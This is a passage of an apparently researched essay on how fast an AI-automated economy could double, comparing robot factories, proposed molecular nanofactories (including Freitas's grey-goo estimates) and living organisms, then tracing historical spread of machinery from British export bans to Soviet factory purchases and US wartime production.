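- Equipment becomes cheaper and wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense if the economy grows a billionfold in that time.
- Factories use more labour and less machinery, because robot labour is cheap.

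The first change, which Binder is most confident about, gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months, including construction delays. With all four changes, the doubling time falls to about six months.

Binder also looked at old production methods. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since then. Over those decades, firms replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. For the 97 industries he could compare across the years, Binder used the calculation to choose the cheapest method.

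The most reliable of these comparisons gives a doubling time of about seven months when we also remove what human workers need. The full set gives four and a half to five months. Binder's central range is four to eight months.

The slow end of that range has much better support. The fast end requires several uncertain changes to work together, and no economy has used that combination. Many of the historical comparisons depend on inflation-adjusted prices, which are weak evidence of whether a 1947 product would meet a modern factory's needs. Binder also did not recalculate the limits on ore and fuel for the new methods, and an economy that doubled every few months would reach those limits sooner.

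Feynman commented that Binder had left out the shrinking that speeds up the Autofac, and argued that tiny machines could multiply quickly and then build full-sized ones. This would require new designs for almost every industrial process, which goes well beyond choosing among methods that have already worked.

### Tasks that people still have to do

Automation may leave a few tasks for people to do, but Binder argues that this would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would leave a little over four years to automate the last tasks. But the freed workers would have to be able to do the remaining work, and they could learn to carry boxes far more easily than to adjust lithography machines.

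Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, are less optimistic about the pace. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that production needs all of them and a large amount of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. With their preferred assumption about how easily tasks can replace one another, output rises by a factor of

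1 / (1 − *s*)

If cognitive tasks account for about a third of the economy, as Jones and Tonetti suppose, perfectly automating all of them would raise output by only 50%. This is a good reason to doubt that AI confined to computers could start an industrial explosion. When *s* is 95%, the formula gives the same twentyfold increase as Binder's argument, though for a different reason, since it does not count workers moving to the remaining tasks.

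Jones and Tonetti's forecast is much slower than Binder's. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. They assume that automation continues as it has since 1950, when machines did an estimated 33% of tasks, compared with 81% in 2023. They got these percentages by asking ChatGPT, and they call this the weakest part of their results. The figures may also have changed since the January version of the paper. Its abstract said that machine productivity grows at least 5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, while the March version puts the gap at 3 points or more.

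Binder asks how fast production could grow after machines take over all the work, while Jones and Tonetti ask how soon gradual automation would speed up growth. Their model also produces explosive growth if machines eventually do everything. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. But the two paths look much alike for the next 75 years, because automation is so slow in both. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

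The main disagreement is therefore about how fast automation will happen. In the fastest case Jones and Tonetti consider, machines improve in every task as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by then, mostly because it predicts earlier automation.

It also matters which tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might keep for decades, such as caring for someone with dementia, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only rewiring is part of building more factories. If people kept doing the others, those tasks could limit growth in total income while the stock of machines kept doubling.

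### Diminishing returns and demand

Economists have also questioned whether capital can keep producing more capital at the same rate. Samuel Hammond makes this case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which responds to a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A standard model of production is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Steady growth from capital alone requires α to be exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, each new unit of capital adds less than the one before, and growth eventually fades.

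Hammond is right about the long run, because land, ore and sunlight do not multiply as robots do, but the effect could be small over the first few doublings. If α were 0.95, growing the capital stock tenfold would reduce its growth rate by only 11%, and growing it a thousandfold would reduce it by 29%. Binder's fuel estimates suggest that specific shortages would slow growth sooner.

Hammond also points out that good ideas are getting harder to find. One study found that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. This matters for Erdil and Besiroglu, who rely partly on AI researchers to produce explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year. In their models, new ideas from a growing population of AI workers can make up for diminishing returns to capital, even with α as low as 0.68. Binder's estimates don't depend on new ideas, so harder research could keep growth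 from accelerating but wouldn't stop the economy from doubling every year.

Demand may be the more serious problem. Hammond argues that if the owners of capital spent their income only on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and much of what was built would sit unused. Binder measures physical output, which can grow even if its price falls to almost nothing, but somebody still has to want it. He estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At least three doublings could therefore be useful, if people could afford the goods or governments paid for them. Beyond that, growth might depend on projects such as weapons or space industry. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year.

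Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments to their case, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, unreliable AI and slow automation. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, says that basic growth models predict acceleration if AI replaces all labour and helps to improve technology. It adds that today's growth may depend on other bottlenecks that those models leave out.

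### What the estimates say about likelihood

The person who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented, fairly, that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. An input-output table can show that American industry has enough machinery, metal and power to reproduce itself quickly, but not when a robot will be able to repair a furnace or whether a government will let robots build a thousand new steel mills. Binder partly accepts this, writing that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

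He argues that slow adoption and regulation would only delay an explosion. A few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks regulation would push the factories into another state or country, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere.

That last claim is plausible for steel, motors and buildings, but much less convincing for the most advanced chips. As long as making those chips requires ASML's machines, a few governments and suppliers would have more power to slow growth than Binder's argument implies.

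## Molecular manufacturing as a comparison

The estimates of one to two years per doubling are for machines of ordinary size. Machines that build with single molecules might copy themselves far faster. They might also make their own computers, in which case their owners would no longer need ASML or TSMC. Nobody has built such machines, so they matter here mainly as a guide to how fast and how self-sufficient production could become if physics were the only limit.

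### From assemblers to nanofactories

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing in a 1981 article and made the idea famous with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). In his proposal, a computer-controlled machine would carry a single reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and press it into place so that a bond formed there. An ordinary chemical plant instead mixes vast numbers of molecules and lets them collide at random.

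The book calls this machine an assembler. A free-standing assembler smaller than most living cells could copy itself if it had its own computer, instructions and fuel. In Drexler's example, a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals makes its first copy in 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are more than 68 billion replicators.

Self-replication seemed necessary because one molecular arm makes almost nothing. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated in 2001 that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make an ounce of material. The early focus on self-replication also came from Drexler's starting point in biology, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*.

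In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described something more like a factory, with arms fixed in place along a production line. The smallest stations join molecules into tiny blocks, and larger stations join those into bigger blocks until the product is finished. If each stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, 30 stages would increase the width from a nanometre to about a metre. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology worked out a fuller design of this kind in 2003. Freitas and Merkle trace his design to earlier plans by Drexler and Merkle.

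Like a welding robot, a single arm in a nanofactory could not copy itself, but the whole factory could make another nanofactory if somebody sent it the designs. A passage that Freitas and Merkle quote contrasts this with a chip plant, which cannot make another chip plant and costs more with each generation. A nanofactory would be made of the same materials it works with, so it should cost no more to make than its other products. The passage calls this kind of copying "exponential assembly" because "self-replication" makes people think of living things.

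A nanofactory that could make all its own parts would have full closure in finished parts. It would still need purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside, so its owner would depend on a chemical plant and a power station.

### Why small machines work faster

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman (not Carl Feynman, who designed the Autofac) imagined a machine shop that builds a smaller machine shop, which builds a smaller one still. He pointed out that a billion lathes 1/4,000 of normal size would together contain less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe, as Freitas and Merkle recount.

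Suppose, as with the Autofac, that small cutting tools move at the same speed as big ones. A small lathe then makes 4,000 cuts in the time the big one makes one. Each of those cuts removes 64 billion times less metal, because length, width and depth all shrink by a factor of 4,000. A billion small lathes would cut about 62 times as much metal per hour as the big lathe, although they weigh only a sixty-fourth as much. If the big lathe takes 1,000 hours (an invented figure) to cut its own weight of metal, each small one takes 15 minutes to cut its own weight.

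The same reasoning gives very short copying times for molecular machines. Drexler's design for a molecular arm has about 4 million atoms and would make about a million placements a second. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a free-standing assembler with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Drexler estimated that a general manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds.

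Small size also helps with precision. Feynman noted that if a machine is only 100 atoms high, a copy that is accurate to half a per cent has exactly the right number of atoms. Size errors would then not build up from one generation to the next, although they can in a metal workshop.

But not everything shrinks well. Feynman warned that small parts would stick together. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working electric car the size of a grain of rice. People assembled its 24 parts with a micromanipulator, and each car cost more than a full-size luxury car. When the engineers put about a tenth of a microgram of lubricant on the wheel bearings, the mechanism seized because the lubricant was too thick.

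Heat is a more general problem. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product unless designers made efficiency a priority. That is 28 kilowatt-hours, roughly half what the Autofac would use. But a one-kilogram nanofactory that made its own mass in 1,000 seconds would give off 100 kilowatts, as much as 50 electric kettles. With a 10-kilowatt power supply, it would need nearly three hours to make the same amount.

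### The dispute about feasibility

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known critic of assemblers. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first was the problem of "fat fingers". When an atom forms a bond, its neighbours move too, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all, and the fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not fit. The second was the problem of "sticky fingers", which was that some atoms would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

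In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He noted that the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, follows instructions without gripping every atom. His machines would likewise hold whole reactive molecules and let ordinary chemical forces form the bond. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, so machines like them could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said that a nanofactory would use neither enzymes nor water. Smalley then argued that pushing two molecules together mechanically would rarely produce the intended reaction.

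Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since cells build complicated molecules to specification. But ribosomes make only proteins, and Drexler wanted to make materials such as diamond in a quite different way. Smalley's last objection is about how many useful reactions would work reliably, which only experiments can determine.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by the US National Research Council, examined the experimental evidence, starting with self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. This already works for materials and simple devices. Even a bacterial ribosome can reassemble in a test tube from about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA. But simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so it fails as products get more complex. If each join had a 99.9% chance of being right, only about one in 22,000 objects with 10,000 joins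 would be perfect.

The committee then considered building with programmed placement. It found no fundamental physical barrier to making patterns at the scale of atoms, but saw "a vast gulf" between the slow, difficult experiments of the time and mass production. If the smallest features in chip-making kept halving every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. To make large objects, molecular machines would also have to make very few errors, work very fast and use energy with almost perfect efficiency. The committee noted that supporters had given technical arguments for all of these, but it called for more experiments because nobody could reliably predict what was attainable.

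### What laboratories have made

The experiments in the review used scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface. Hla and colleagues used one to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Illinois removed chosen hydrogen atoms from the surface of a silicon wafer. Australian researchers reported in 2004 that they had used gaps made this way to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

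That method has since produced working devices. In 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that grew out of the Australian work, reported an 11-qubit quantum processor based on two small clusters of phosphorus atoms in silicon. Slow placement is acceptable for such a processor because it needs so few placed atoms, but a nanofactory would have to place trillions of trillions of them.

Chemists have made more progress in running large numbers of molecular machines than in making flexible ones. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids and joins them together. About a billion billion of these machines could work at once. Each join took about 12 hours, while a ribosome makes around 20 a second. The machine was also inflexible, because the order of the amino acids was built into the thread.

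No laboratory appears to have made a molecular arm that can build another arm. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI might develop nanotechnology quickly, without an industrial explosion first. Laboratory work so far neither supports nor rules out that possibility, since people did all of it at a human pace.

### What living things show

Because no nanofactory exists to measure, Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the highest possible speed of replication. Freitas gives 15 to 20 minutes as the doubling time of the fastest bacteria, but the record is probably closer to 10 minutes. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, and *Vibrio natriegens* grows about twice as fast, according to The Climate Biotech Podcast's *Enabling Tools for Non-Model Organisms with Henry Lee*.

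Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such simple replicators could rebuild an economy. The replicators would eventually have to stop copying themselves and make more complex machines, guided either by something like instinct or by instructions from AI, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions. Flies are weak and not very clever, so Davidson and Hadshar also consider rats, whose populations take weeks to double. They therefore treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which a whole economy could double.

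Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how short the doubling time could become by extrapolating from past cost trends. Five percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. They start with a doubling time of one year and assume that it becomes ten times shorter each time the number of robots grows by a factor of between ten and 100,000. By the time there were 100 trillion robots, the doubling time would be a few days on the most cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the most optimistic. The last result is absurd, which suggests that past cost trends are a poor guide to physical limits.

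The animals are better evidence, but they rely heavily on materials made elsewhere. A fly larva eats sugars and amino acids that other organisms have already made, much as the Autofac takes in a package of steel castings and electronics. *E. coli* takes about an hour to double, instead of 20 minutes, when it has only sugar and mineral salts and must make everything else itself.

Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours, according to Binder in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*. But he points out that algae cannot generate electricity, hold a stable shape at large scale or send energy over long distances. Algae show that matter can copy itself within hours, but neither algae nor rats can make lathes or the other goods an economy needs.

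### How energy limits the speed

Binder uses thermodynamics to reach a similar range. In part 4 of his series, he leaves out molecular manufacturing and asks how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build, given decades of engineering progress. That time depends on how much material the system needs and how much energy each kilogram takes to make.

The energy needed per kilogram of material cannot fall much, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum for turning ore into metal. But solar panels can be much lighter if they don't need the heavy materials that let ordinary panels last 25 years. Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. The whole system, including batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would take about ten days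 to generate the energy used to make it.

The factories that make this equipment take energy to build too, and in an economy that doubles every few weeks they have little time to repay it. If *g* is the daily growth rate, Binder's figures give a payback time of 10.4 + 154*g* days. Since the payback time limits growth, the maximum rate satisfies

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

This gives growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Binder's estimates range from about ten days to a month across all his designs, with transport delays of up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain.

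Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might hold growth back more than energy does, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from basic physics. With present technology, free energy would raise his maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, since machine tools and steel would then set the limit. Building 100 terawatts of his solar design, several times the world's present power use, would also take more iodine and more caesium than current reserves contain.

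Nanotechnology would not remove the energy limit. A nanotechnological economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would need batteries and cables that obey the same physics, so Binder expects it would still take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, the thickness of the solar panels would set the limit, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Drexler's energy figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram implies a similar time. A square metre of Binder's film would take 10 megajoules to make and, at an average output of 40 watts, would generate that much energy in about three days. A nanofactory might copy itself within an hour if it drew on a large existing power station, but an economy of nanofactories would also have to build the power stations.

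### Runaway replication

Free-living replicators could avoid that limit for a while by consuming matter that already contains energy. The living matter on a typical square metre of land holds about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there on a clear day. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worried that replicators might consume the living world, and wrote that "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." People soon called this scenario "grey goo", though Freitas prefers "global ecophagy", which means eating the environment.

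Freitas estimated how quickly replicators could consume the carbon in living things, which is enough to make about 1.2 trillion tonnes of them. If the first replicator and all its descendants copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would use it all in about 110 doublings, or three hours. Freitas's own figure is 7,600 seconds, just over two hours, because he assumes each finished part starts work before the rest of the copy is complete.

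Those figures leave out several delays. The wind would take about a month to spread replicators around the world from a single release, although a million release sites would cut this to 40 minutes. Shortages of particular elements would also slow copying. Early nanomachine designs use so much sulphur relative to the amount in living things and soil that copying might take up to 41 times longer.

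Freitas emphasises the limit set by waste heat. He calculates that the replicators would need about 20 months to finish if they gave off 100 megajoules per kilogram and warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C. This figure seems to cover only the last doubling. By a rule he gives elsewhere in the paper, the heat-limited phase would last about twice as long. Faster replicators would make the Earth hotter and be easier to detect. Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined allows early detection, provided somebody is watching and has defences ready.

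Critics quickly questioned how much warning heat would give. In a mailing-list reply, a writer signing as Hal considered replicators released by an attacker in many places at once. By his reading of Freitas's equations, they would not warm the planet noticeably until they had consumed about a millionth of all living matter. The temperature would reach 100°C after six or seven more doublings, which would take minutes. Converting the rest would take weeks, but everything would already be dead. McCluskey argued that replicators could also arrange their work so that heat slowed them less than Freitas assumed.

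Hal's objection is serious. The 20 months apply to replicators that limit their own speed to avoid detection, and an attacker who did not mind being noticed would have no reason to limit it. Heat would still give useful warning of a slow or local outbreak. For a fast attack, defenders would need to find the replicators before they warmed anything, perhaps by constantly sampling soil and seawater. Freitas proposes this kind of sampling for the sea floor, where he thinks about 20,000 tonnes of replicators worldwide would also warm the water detectably.

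All of this assumes a machine that would be extremely hard to build. It would have to digest wood, leaves, insects and bacteria, survive outdoors, and carry its own computer and instructions. Freitas thought such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident. In the near term, he was more worried about simple replicators that live on one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads. The world had about 30 billion tonnes of road asphalt, and vehicles would spread the replicators.

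### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed free-living replicators. He and Phoenix made the case in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarised their argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to make things.

Making a laptop does not require the equipment a replicator would need to survive in the wild. A nanofactory can receive its instructions through a cable and its chemicals in purified form, so it needs no equipment for moving around or finding raw materials. It would stop if someone cut off its power or chemicals. It could still build another nanofactory when its owner ordered one, so production capacity could double as quickly as it would with that equipment.

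This is a convincing answer to the fear of accidents, because nobody would have a commercial reason to build the dangerous machine, but it is much weaker against misuse. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody might build a runaway replicator deliberately, and a general-purpose nanofactory might make that easier. A nanofactory could also make ordinary weapons in large numbers without any runaway replication. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had distracted from strategic competition between countries.

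### Factories, nanofactories and organisms

The figures for ordinary factories assume that AI and robots do all the work.

| | Ordinary factories | Nanofactories | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A large network of plants, mines and power stations | A desktop machine, plus a supply of power and chemicals | From about a micrometre (bacteria) to a few hundred grams (rats) |
| Doubling time | One to two years, or perhaps four to eight months with other production methods | About 1,000 seconds for the machine itself; days or weeks if it must also build its power supply | 10 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria, hours for algae, days for fruit flies, weeks for rats |
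| Closure | Nearly full for world industry as a whole, but no single country has it in the most advanced robots | Full in finished parts, if the designs work; chemicals, power and instructions come from outside | Full in parts; animals and most bacteria need food, while algae need only light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Ease of hiding | Hard to hide, because of the buildings, deliveries and power lines | Easy to hide when idle or slow; at full speed, each kilogram gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat | Easy to hide, since a culture fits in a flask and resembles natural life |
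| State of the evidence | Working factories with human staff, plus growth calculations | Theoretical designs, and experiments that place a few atoms or join a few molecules | Direct measurement, but no organism makes machines as it grows |

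## Historical cases of productive machinery spreading

Governments and firms have tried for centuries to control who has productive machinery. The English Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting frames in 1695. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between then and 1799 against exporting machines or luring skilled workers abroad. These machines could not copy themselves without people, but their history shows which parts of production spread easily and which did not.

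### Britain's bans on exporting machines

Eighteenth-century Britain led the world in textile machinery and steam engines, and its government wanted to keep them from France in particular. Anyone caught exporting a banned machine could lose it, pay a £200 fine and spend a year in prison. Recruiting a worker to go abroad carried a £500 fine and a year in prison. Workers who left could lose their nationality and property.

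Smugglers evaded the export ban by hiding machine parts in ordinary packages and sending them to small ports such as Rye, where fishermen took them across the Channel. By 1824 smugglers charged 15 to 20% to deliver a machine to northern France, so for a French buyer the ban worked much like a moderate tax.

Skilled workers were even harder to stop, because port officials could not easily tell a mechanic from a labourer. The historian J. R. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, brought workers from Lancashire and introduced the spinning jenny, a hand-worked machine that spun several threads at once, and the water frame, a spinning machine that used rollers and water power.

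Most new British technologies were in use abroad within ten years, according to Rosenbloom's *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (2025). The spinning jenny reached the Continent in four years, the Newcomen steam engine in nine and the water frame in ten. The spinning mule took 20 years, though war between Britain and France may explain part of the delay.

A machine was of little use without someone who understood it. In 1783 a spinning mule arrived in Philadelphia, where Joseph Hague tried and failed to assemble it, although he had built the city's first known jenny about eight years earlier. Jeremy concludes that introducing a new technology to a country required an informed mechanic as well as the hardware. Once people there had adopted it, they could learn about improvements from drawings and books.

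American investors needed mechanics like Samuel Slater, who left Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a textile mechanic. By 1790 he had joined two Rhode Island manufacturers to set up a water-powered spinning mill. The machines took rare skill to build, but so little to operate that ten children and one adult supervisor ran the mill.

Other trades needed skill at every stage. From 1820 the Fourchambault ironworks in central France hired about fifty British workers, mostly puddlers, who stirred molten iron to remove its carbon. The manager, Georges Dufaud, later told a government inquiry that Frenchmen who had started this work in their early twenties were still less skilful than the British, though he expected their children to catch up.

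Even after the Americans had the machines and the mechanics, they took a long time to compete with Britain. In 1800 American mills had 2,000 cotton spindles, and British mills had 3.3 million. In 1807 New England's mills made cloth worth only about 8% of what the United States imported from Britain. The American industry grew quickly once the Embargo Act of that year cut off the trade, and tariffs protected it later. American mills had about a sixth as many spindles as British mills by 1846 and a third by the 1880s. Britain led in making cloth for most of a century, although it had kept its machines to itself for only about a decade. Its large mills and cheaper labour and capital probably did much more than its export laws to preserve that lead.

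The laws also divided British manufacturers. Lacemakers in Nottingham wanted to keep lace machines out of France, but the machine builders wanted to sell them there. French workshops could make the frames, but the more difficult inner mechanisms still came from Nottingham. In 1842, 150 men in the city were making lace machines for France and only 12 were making them for British customers. Like the chips in a robot, the mechanisms were imported parts that the suppliers might have used as a chokepoint, but they chose to profit from selling them.

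In 1824 Parliament let skilled workers emigrate but kept the ban on exporting many machines. In a Commons debate two years later, a speaker complained that British machine makers had £20,000 of orders they could not fill, while skilled workers left to build the same machines abroad (UK Parliament, *Exportation of Machinery*). From 1825 exporters could apply for licences, and the government refused only about 10% of 2,098 applications. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found from official records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament repealed the remaining restrictions in 1843.

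### Machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe, is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal. Workshops use machine tools to make parts for other machines, including more machine tools, so the machine tool industry is the closest thing in history to machines that make machines.

Good tools also made other machines easier to copy. In 1824 a parliamentary committee heard evidence on what a foreign workshop would need to reproduce British textile machinery. London engineers, led by Henry Maudslay, thought that drawings from an encyclopaedia would be enough. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said that even a model would not be enough and that the workshop would need a full-size machine. Jeremy thinks Maudslay probably overestimated his foreign rivals because they did not yet have the precision metal-cutting tools he had developed. By the early 1840s British firms could export machine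 tools more or less freely, although many textile machines still needed a licence.

In the United States, machine building grew partly out of textile mills. The Boston Manufacturing Company, which began production in 1815, had to build all its own equipment at first. As Rosenbloom describes, specialist machine makers later split off from the textile firms, and some began making other products, such as steam locomotives.

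A simpler design could let many more workshops make a machine. In the 1820s, a 24-horsepower low-pressure steam engine needed a cylinder about 26 inches across, which only a few American shops could machine. A high-pressure engine of the same power needed a cylinder only 9 inches across, which most general machine shops could handle. The high-pressure engine burned more fuel, but firewood was cheap in most of the country. A government survey in 1838 identified almost 250 engine builders, most of whom had made five or fewer of the engines it recorded.

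The federal government paid for another important advance, the making of guns from interchangeable parts. Its armouries at Springfield and Harpers Ferry spent decades learning to do this with precise gauges and special-purpose machines. Rosenbloom thinks their methods probably cost more than British hand work until at least the mid-1840s, so the methods would not have survived without public money. Americans had smuggled machines out of Britain in the 1780s, but in 1853 Britain sent industrialists to study American factories. A parliamentary committee then recommended setting up an armoury with American machinery.

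Toolmakers carried these methods from guns to sewing machines, typewriters, bicycles and eventually cars. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) set out "technological convergence", meaning that very different industries came to share the same production problems. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to others. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) emphasises that this learning created a pool of shared knowledge in a competitive industry.

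Competition among machine tool makers made it hard for any one supplier to become a chokepoint. In *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, Thomson finds that many types of firm invented, made and sold machine tools between 1820 and 1930. German firms learned much from American ones in the late nineteenth century, and small and medium-sized companies dominated the industry in both countries. Some European dealers in American tools later began making their own.

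The industry shows that machines for making machines can spread widely. But this took decades, and the tools were ones that a small firm could afford and a skilled mechanic could understand. ASML's lithography machines also make parts for other machines, but ASML has no comparable group of small rivals.

### The Soviet purchase of whole factories

A country that wanted factories quickly could buy complete ones instead. In the 1920s the Soviet government let Western manufacturers set up and run plants on its territory. Under the First Five-Year Plan, which began in 1928, it turned to buying foreign plants outright, according to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build Soviet Machine*.

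The best-known purchase was the Stalingrad tractor factory. Albert Kahn's Detroit architecture firm made the building in sections in the United States and shipped it over in 1929 (Buck-Morss, 2015). Its planned capacity was about 40,000 tractors a year, according to a report from the time, JTA's *Soviet Commissions Detroit Jewish Architect to Design $4,000,000 Tractor Factories*. In early 1930 Kahn's firm became consulting architect to the Soviet Union and took on the design of factories throughout the Five-Year Plan.

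Foreign experts came with the factories. American engineers directed the assembly at Stalingrad, and more than 400 Americans lived there full-time, according to Coolidge Review's *Who Built the USSR?*. Soviet industry could then make only the simplest machine tools, so the new plants relied on foreign production equipment. By Soviet figures, the country imported 300,000 high-quality machine tools between 1929 and 1940. The United States sent it thousands more during the Second World War, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. War losses must explain some of the need for these later imports, but after a decade of buying factories, the country was still not self-sufficient in machine tools.

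The sellers had little control over what the buyer did next. The tractor plants had switched to making tanks by the start of the war, according to Melnikova-Raich (2011). The technology also spread to China, where a new plant in Luoyang, built with Soviet help, made the country's first tractor in 1958. It was an exact copy of a model that the Stalingrad factory produced.

American companies gained contracts, and the Soviet state gained an industry that it owned entirely. Many of the Soviet specialists who had arranged the deals did not benefit for long, because Stalin's purges later destroyed much of the country's industrial elite. The new factories therefore spread productive capacity from the United States to the Soviet Union, but concentrated it there in the hands of the state.

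### American conversion to war production

The United States had plenty of factories, engineers and machine tools in 1940, but most of them were making civilian goods. In December 1940, President Roosevelt called for the country to become an "arsenal of democracy". Aircraft production doubled within about a year and doubled again the year after. By 1945 the country had made 304,000 aircraft, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Macmillan's *Financing the War*, a textbook chapter, gives 296,000, along with 86,000 tanks and 6,500 cargo and naval ships. Henry Kaiser's shipyards built nearly 1,500 of the ships in three years.

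Doubling every year is about as fast as the growth calculations predict for a fully automated economy. But the wartime growth was in a few products, and much of it came from moving existing workers, steel and factories out of civilian production. War output peaked in late 1943. The record is good evidence of how quickly a rich economy can change what it makes, but weaker evidence of how quickly its whole stock of machinery could double.

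At first the main obstacle was that firms did not want to invest. Many business owners expected the Depression to return after the war and leave them with factories they could not use, according to a research summary by EBSCO. The government offered cheap loans and a tax rule that let firms write off 20% of the cost of a new defence plant each year. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it also set up the War Production Board, according to the U.S. Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production*.

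Where private money was still lacking, the government built the factories itself. Its Defense Plant Corporation owned munitions plants and leased them to manufacturers. One of the largest, the Dodge plant in Chicago, covered 6.3 million square feet. The corporation's investments accounted for 96% of American synthetic rubber production, 90% of magnesium and 71% of aircraft and aircraft engines, according to the journal American Affairs. By the end of the war it owned between 10 and 12% of the country's industrial capacity.

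The manufacturers gained large orders without risking much of their own money, and the government kept control because it was both the owner and the main customer. It then gave up much of this control. By September 1947 it had transferred about $4.6 billion worth of industrial property to its disposal agency, nearly all of it from the Defense Plant Corporation. The agency had sold $1.6 billion worth, including $350 million of property that the government kept a right to take back.

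A government facing an industrial explosion could likewise own the robot factories while private firms ran them. Whether it later sold them would depend on politics. In the 1940s the government relied on millions of workers, taxpayers and voters, but the owner of an automated factory might need far fewer of them.

### When AI can supply the skill

In all these cases, how fast machinery spread depended much on the supply of skilled people. A spinning mule was useless in Philadelphia without someone who could assemble it, the Stalingrad tractor plant needed hundreds of Americans, and American war production could grow quickly because the country already had many experienced engineers and workers. AI might remove this limit. If software could assemble, run and repair a machine, the next buyer would not have to find an expert like Samuel Slater or wait for a generation of apprentices to be trained.

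That could make machinery spread much faster than it did in the past, but shortages of ore, power and chips would remain. American ironmakers knew about the better British methods for decades before they could use them, because they lacked enough cheap coal. They didn't work out how to use local hard coal until the early 1840s, and they remained uncompetitive with Britain until the 1890s.

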